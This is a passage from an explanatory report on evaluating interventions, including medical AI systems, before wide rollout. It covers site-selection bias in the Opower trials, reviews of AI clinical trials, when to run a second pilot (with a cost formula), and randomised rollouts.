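The trial is moderate evidence that trained peer leaders reduced one risky behaviour for a few months, and weak evidence that CHANGE chose them better than the popularity rule. It had no group with randomly chosen leaders, so it can't show whether mapping friendships was worth the effort. The team has since tried a related approach to preventing violence among homeless youth. In 2021, Rice and colleagues intended to offer the algorithm free online to any agency, but thought they might first need more research on putting it into practice.

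### Sites that go first

A result that is correct at one site can mislead people at other sites. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines this problem using unusually good data from Opower, an American company that works with electricity suppliers to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, Opower had begun 111 randomised trials involving 8.6 million households.

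At the first ten sites, which had over 500,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent. Allcott used detailed data from those sites to predict the effect at the next 101, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. The actual average reduction at the later sites was 1.26 per cent. The two prediction methods were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, overstating the benefit by a third to a half. Nationally, the error would have been worth between $560 million and $920 million in the first year.

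Allcott found several causes. Suppliers in richer, more environmentally minded areas signed up earlier, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many suppliers also began with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save. These were sensible decisions, but they made the early results unrepresentative. An even earlier experiment, with notices hung by hand on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites.

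Allcott describes the same pattern in hospitals, citing two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation became almost twice as common after the trials found it effective, but patients at other hospitals were significantly more likely to die. A pilot can also understate the benefit elsewhere, since an innovative hospital may already have fixed most of the delays that an AI system is meant to reduce.

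Results from elsewhere can still be useful to a site. In Opower's case, a randomised trial at other sites was a better guide than a before-and-after comparison at the site itself.

Nobody can yet do a similar analysis for most medical AI. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials and found that no two had tested the same system in the same clinical context. They classed 40 of the trials (74 per cent) as positive, partly on the basis of the trial authors' interpretations. Results for systems that predict risks or advise clinicians were mixed, and depended on how well the system fitted into daily work, which is likely to differ between hospitals.

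Older reviews give similar success rates. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 63 per cent of 86 trials were at one centre and 81 per cent had favourable results. Four groups ran 24 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 trials by Lam and colleagues, in which 59 per cent were at one centre and 77 per cent were positive. These figures may overstate a new hospital's chance of success. Han and colleagues consider it likely that journals publish favourable trials more often, and the hospitals that run trials are often the ones best equipped to make a system work.

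### Going on, trying a second site, revising or stopping

Going straight to a full trial makes sense when every important rate is good enough, any repairs have worked in live use, and the trial sites resemble the pilot site in the ways that matter. The Los Angeles team could reasonably have moved to a full trial after its 2016 pilots, because staff had trained nearly all the leaders they needed, most participants came back for the survey, and the message had clearly spread in two of the three groups. The size of the gain over the popularity rule was not a good reason to proceed, and a more cautious team would have planned for more networks and a group with randomly chosen leaders.

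A second pilot is most useful when the system worked in the first but its success may have depended on the site. The second site should differ in whatever seems most likely to make the system fail. After a pilot at a teaching hospital with new scanners, for example, the X-ray team might choose a small hospital with an old scanner and no radiologist at night. Choosing at random is less efficient. If the software would fail at one hospital in five, there is a 36 per cent chance that it would fail at one or both of two hospitals picked at random.

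Whether a second pilot is worth the money depends on what it might prevent. Let T be the cost of the trial, q the chance that it would fail because of a problem at other sites, d the chance that a second pilot would reveal the problem in time, and C the cost of that pilot. The pilot pays for itself if

q × d × T > C.

Suppose the trial costs £1.2 million, close to the British average that Bond and colleagues cite. If a second pilot costs £100,000 and has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the problem, it is worth running if q is above about 14 per cent. That threshold is not high, given how many British trials miss their recruitment targets. If waiting six months also means losing £80,000 worth of benefits to patients, q has to be above 25 per cent. The formula leaves out the chance that an unlucky pilot will put a team off a good system. It also leaves out harms that a second pilot could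 prevent, since a failed trial wastes the time of hundreds of participants and can convince people that a system is useless when the fault was in how the trial was run.

Revision is the right choice when the team knows what went wrong and can change it. The team should then test the change in live use before the trial, but it doesn't need to repeat the whole pilot.

A team should not proceed to a full trial if the system has caused serious harm that the team cannot reliably prevent, or if preventing it requires something no ordinary site could afford. It should also stop if even the best plausible result would be too small to matter. For example, if the pilot shows that radiologists already read every film on the day it arrives, reordering the queue could save a patient a few hours at most. That would make no difference to the patient, so it would not justify the cost of a large trial.

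### When a randomised rollout can replace the pilot

Sometimes the best plan is to skip the pilot and introduce the system to a randomly chosen part of the service. Opower could do this because it only had to leave some households off the mailing list. Households could opt out by calling their supplier, and only about 0.6 per cent did so in the first year. Electricity meters recorded the outcome for everyone, so nobody had to answer a survey.

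A small pilot would have revealed almost nothing about the savings. Opower's sites averaged about 77,000 households, and the typical margin of error was about 0.35 percentage points either way. With 60 households, the margin would have been very roughly 13 points, while the effect was little more than one point.

The same approach would suit an AI system that chooses what time of day a clinic sends appointment reminders. A badly timed message does little damage, and the clinic can return to the old schedule within minutes. It also already records who attends. The clinic could randomly assign patients to the new or old schedule, starting with 1 per cent of them for a few days to catch gross errors before expanding. The final analysis would include all of these patients, and the clinic would have an answer before a separate pilot had finished recruiting.

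Speed is a serious argument for this approach, because the supplier may replace the model several times before a conventional trial ends, and a pilot adds to the wait. However, many of the problems that pilots expose, such as missing data, absent participants and staff who ignore the output, have little to do with the model version and will remain after the model is replaced.

The safety of the approach is also limited by the least reversible thing the system can do. Where a mistake cannot be undone, as with a delayed cancer diagnosis or an eviction, a small, closely watched pilot should come first.

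Random assignment within a site does not remove the bias from which sites go first. Opower's early estimates all came from randomised trials, and they still overstated the effect elsewhere. If ten hospitals are willing to use a system, the organisers can draw lots to decide which five start now and which start in six months. The early results will then represent all ten, though not the hospitals that never volunteered.
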